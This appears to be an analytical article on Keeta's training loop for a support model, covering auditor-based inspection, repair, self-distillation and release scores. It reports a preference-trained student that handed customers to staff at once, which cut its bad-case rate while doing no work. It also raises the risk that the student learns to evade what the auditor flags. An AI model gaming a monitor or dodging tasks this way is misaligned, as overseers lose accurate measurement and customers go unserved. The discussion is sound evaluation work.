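
An external frontier model inspects the student's conversations around the clock. Its input includes the dialogue, the tool results, the state of the order and the policy that applied, but leaves out which model answered, which experiment the conversation belonged to, and any earlier quality score. Those details could lead it to repeat an old verdict or favour a supposedly better version.

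A screening step first gives each conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and lists the evidence for it. A low rating or a request for a human can raise the score, but neither is enough to mark a conversation as a strong suspect. A full inspection is expensive, so Keeta fills its limited capacity from three groups:

- conversations with high scores and strong evidence, which yield the most failures
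- borderline conversations, which show where the screening is unsure
- conversations with low scores or of rare types, which can reveal new kinds of failure

The auditor then analyses each selected conversation and links every conclusion to evidence. An independent reviewer challenges the analysis, and a final check requires a single identifiable wrong turn and a complete set of evidence. If the case can't be confirmed, the system records it as inconclusive or sends it to a person. Only confirmed failures can lead to training. The reported rate is

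confirmed failures / all conversations in the set

Jiang and colleagues count inconclusive cases as neither good nor bad, but they keep these cases in the denominator, along with conversations that never reached full inspection. Both groups therefore affect the rate the same way good conversations do.

Two conversations from Saudi Arabia on 1 August illustrate the procedure. In the first, a customer wanted a refund for an order they had cancelled because the driver was late. The student never gave a refund status, and the system displayed an order from the wrong restaurant. But the student's order lookup had returned nothing, and in that case the policy allows it only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. The first review rejected the auditor's analysis, and a second confirmed that the student had behaved correctly. The inspection took 26 minutes.

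In the second case, a customer who had paid for an order that was never confirmed told the student which restaurant it was from. The student looked up a different restaurant's order, delivered three days earlier, and reported that it had no refund request. The customer corrected it. The student acknowledged the mistake, but the next order card still showed the old order. The conversation ended with a transfer to staff before anyone had checked the right order. The inspection confirmed this failure in 18.5 minutes.

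### Finding the cause and writing a repair

The student may not have been at fault in the second case, because the lookup tool had also returned the old order. In the next step, attribution, Keeta therefore assigns each confirmed failure to the model, the policy text or prompt, a tool or the surrounding software, the auditor, or the infrastructure. It checks the cause by controlled replay where feasible. If the cause remains unclear, the case keeps an "unknown" label. Only model failures go into training, and engineers or policy owners handle the rest.

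For a model failure, the system finds the first wrong decision and cuts the conversation just before it. Later turns aren't useful as training examples, because they follow from a mistake that a corrected student wouldn't make. If the earliest fault is in a tool, the system sends the whole case to tool repair, even if the student also made mistakes later.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then writes the smallest change that would make the decision acceptable. It has information about how the conversation went wrong, but the repair may use only facts that the student had at the time. For example, if a tool returned "not picked up" and the student told the customer that the food was still being prepared, the repair can remove the unsupported claim but can't add an order status that arrived later. The repair must also follow the policy in force that day.

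An independent verifier accepts a repair only if it passes seven checks, including whether the model was at fault, whether the repair corrects the fault, and whether it follows the policy. Acceptance means the decision was reasonable, but it doesn't show that the conversation would have ended well.

For the last update, this process produced 280 usable repairs. Keeta limited near-duplicates, usually to two for repeated transfers to staff and five for formulaic words of comfort. It kept repairs made under old policies because each one includes the policy that applied. In the same way, a correct answer based on the online shop's 30-day return window would still be a good example if the prompt included the 30-day rule. Keeta wants the student to learn to follow whatever policy it receives. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this works across policy versions.

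### A teacher that sees the diagnosis

Keeta trains the student by self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student. The student gets the conversation up to the cut and writes a new reply. The teacher, frozen at the start of the update, gets the same conversation plus the diagnosis, the original mistake and the repair. It computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's reply.

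Write p_t(v) for the student's probability of token v at position t and q_t(v) for the teacher's. The loss at that position is

ℓ_t = max( 0, Σ q_t(v) · ln[ q_t(v) / p_t(v) ] )

where the sum covers the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. Suppose the student is 90% likely to begin looking up the old order and 10% likely to ask which order the customer means. If the diagnosis changes the teacher's probabilities to 5% and 95%, the loss is about 2.0. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two models initially agree and the loss is zero. That helps to preserve the student's other behaviour, even though the training set consists entirely of failures.

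The student never sees the diagnosis, so it has to learn to make the better decision without it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, warns that a hint becomes riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise it. The review cites a relative loss of up to 17% in models that reason at length. Keeta's rule against using later facts removes one source of this problem, but the teacher still sees a complete repaired reply.

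### The release decision

Each candidate is tested on 559 simulated cases, in which one program plays the customer and another keeps track of orders and refunds. A refund counts only if the student actually carries it out in the simulated system. To pass, the student has to take the required steps, avoid forbidden ones and reach the right outcome. The inspection procedure then reads the same conversations and looks for bad replies along the way. The combined score is

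S = ½ · [ simulation accuracy + (100 − bad-case rate) ]

A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version. It then serves part of the live traffic alongside GPT-5.4, and a person has to approve its promotion. The results were:

| Version | Dates in 2026 | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 30 July–11 August | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
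| V1 | 11–18 August | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 18–27 August | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 |
| V3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 |
| V4 | 10–24 September | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 5–15 October | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Throughout | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |

The combined score never fell, but some of the gains were tiny. One of the 559 cases changes the score by 0.09 points, so V4's lead of 0.11 over V3 amounts to about one case. The score also has no separate limits for regions or languages, so a version could get worse in Portuguese and still pass.

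The rule sets no minimum for the live comparison either. Keeta started V2 from V1, which had scored higher offline than V0 but was 8 points behind GPT-5.4 in customer satisfaction. The satisfaction gap closed between V1 and V4, while the bad-case rate hardly changed. Ratings were sparse in the early periods, so some of this movement is noise, but the offline score still predicted customer satisfaction poorly.

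### How much did the student really improve?

V5's 1.97% is 11 bad cases out of 559, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4. A rough test that treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 1%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Keeta chose V5 from four variants of the training loss using these same 559 cases, which tends to make the chosen variant look better than it is. But the other three had 10, 14 and 16 bad cases, all fewer than V4's 23, so the choice of variant explains little of the drop from V4 to V5. The counts are provisional because two of the four review batches had not passed final acceptance.

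A greater concern is that the test uses the same inspection procedure as the training loop. Keeta kept the training failures out of the test cases, which prevents the student from memorising answers, but the student can still learn what the auditor flags. Any mistake the auditor misses is left out of both the training set and the bad-case rate.

The rate is also only a lower bound on the true failure rate, and only if every confirmed failure is real. Suppose V4 and V5 both fail in 6% of conversations. If the inspection confirms 69% of V4's failures but only 33% of V5's, the measured rates will be 4.1% and 2.0%, almost exactly the published figures. This could happen if training removed the mistakes that the auditor detects and left the others. There is no evidence that it did, but Jiang and colleagues haven't reported how many failures the screening misses or calibrated the inspection against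 human labels in the languages Keeta serves.

Simulation accuracy is a more independent measure because it depends on executed actions and the final state of the order. It rose by only 1.1 points (about six cases) from V0 to V5, and V5 did slightly worse than V4. But nobody has yet measured how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.

It would help most if Keeta's staff labeled a random sample of the conversations that passed inspection. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach at Airbnb, where a support system collects labels from human agents as they work, including which of two replies is better.

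Attribution errors are another possible problem, because they can add tool faults to the training set or leave out the student's own mistakes. Attribution relies partly on a model's judgment, and its accuracy is unreported.

### Why imitation and preference training failed

Keeta also tried two other ways of learning from the repairs, each starting from V4 with the same training budget:

| Training method | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Combined score |
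|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the repaired reply | Not tested | Not tested | – |
| Prefer the repair to the original mistake | 15.1% | 1.88% | 56.61 |
| Self-distillation (V5) | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 |

Imitation training made the student call tools continuously, and Keeta stopped it after a one-case check. Preference training produced a student that transferred customers to staff in its first reply. This student had even fewer bad cases than V5 because it ended conversations before it could make many mistakes, so an operator that watched only the bad-case rate would have released it.

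Jiang and colleagues attribute both failures to the small number of repairs. A few hundred fixed replies don't specify how the student should behave elsewhere, whereas the teacher's probabilities in self-distillation do. This is plausible, since imitation had worked well with the 15,000 conversations used for V0. But the comparison gave these methods only the repairs, without replay of earlier examples, so imitation with replay might have worked too.

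The ablation also does not show how much the diagnosis and the verified repair contribute. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics. The teacher was a copy of the same model that could also see a stronger model's solution. On text problems, the students gained 1.95 points whether those solutions were right or wrong. On problems with images, they gained 3.7 points from right solutions and 3.0 from wrong ones. Models trained to imitate the same solutions to the image problems gained 2.1 points from right ones and 0.9 from wrong ones.

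Right and wrong solutions changed most of the teacher's probabilities in nearly the same way. They differed mainly on the final answer, and 69% of the students' attempts hit the length limit before reaching it. A support decision is much shorter, and choosing the wrong order can be the entire mistake. Verification therefore probably matters more at Keeta, but confirming that would require an experiment with unverified repairs.

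Some of the gain may not come from the hint. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports mathematics experiments in which a small Qwen model gained 3.1 points when the teacher was given a polished solution, 1.8 when it was given nothing, and 1.7 when it was given the answer to a different problem. The teacher ran in reasoning mode while the student answered directly, so the two differed even without a hint. If both run in the same mode, a teacher without a hint starts out identical to the student, and the student can't learn anything from it. For Keeta, a teacher given the diagnosis of an unrelated case would be a more useful control than one given no hint.

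### Savings

Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%, and replacing it for half the traffic would cut it by 35.8%. Full replacement would cut the cost of running the model itself by 92.8%. These figures imply that of every $100 Keeta originally spent on serving, about $76 went to GPT-5.4 and $24 to machines Keeta needs either way. Full replacement would reduce the $76 to about $5.50.

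The savings calculation covers the remaining GPT-5.4 traffic, the student's processors and the fixed machine cost. It leaves out research and additional staff, and it doesn't list the inspection. The inspection could use up a noticeable part of the saving, because it runs a frontier model around the clock and takes about 20 minutes on a difficult case.

GPT-5.4 is also an expensive baseline. Keeta could have switched to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna without training anything. Luna did worse than V5 in the tests, with 91.6% of simulated cases passed and 5.55% bad cases, but that difference may not justify building the loop for an operator with less traffic.

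V5's median reply time was also 27.7% shorter than GPT-5.4's, but its average was only 18.4% shorter, which suggests that a few replies were very slow.

### The live comparison with GPT-5.4

The live comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on the auditor or the simulator. Both models served customers in the same regions at the same time, with the same surrounding software. Keeta changed that software between versions, so the student's absolute results in August and October aren't comparable. But each change reached both models at once, so comparing the two within a period is fair as long as the split of customers was effectively random.

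Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars. V5 led by 1.7 points with a p-value of 0.47, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +6.4 points. A large loss of satisfaction is therefore unlikely, but the result doesn't show that V5 is better or rule out a loss of 2 points.

There is some evidence that the student improved over time. Its gap with GPT-5.4 moved 6.3 points in its favor between V0 and V5, and the published p-values imply that chance alone would produce a change this large about 5% of the time. Training may not explain all of the change. Keeta also fixed software and policy faults that it found by inspecting the student's conversations, so the fixes may have helped the student more than GPT-5.4, even though both received them.

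Ratings also miss some failures, such as false promises that customers haven't yet discovered. Keeta monitors how often each model transfers customers to staff, but Jiang and colleagues don't report the rates. If V5 transfers more of the difficult cases, its ratings and bad-case rate could both improve even if its answers don't, and the preference-trained student is an extreme example of this.

The average may also hide differences between types of request. V5's satisfaction was 5.9 points higher than GPT-5.4's on food quality and 4.3 higher on late deliveries, but 3.3 points lower on refunds and compensation. Each group had few ratings, so these figures justify only a closer look at refunds. Even for the overall comparison, narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take about five and a half times as many ratings, or roughly two months at the October rate.
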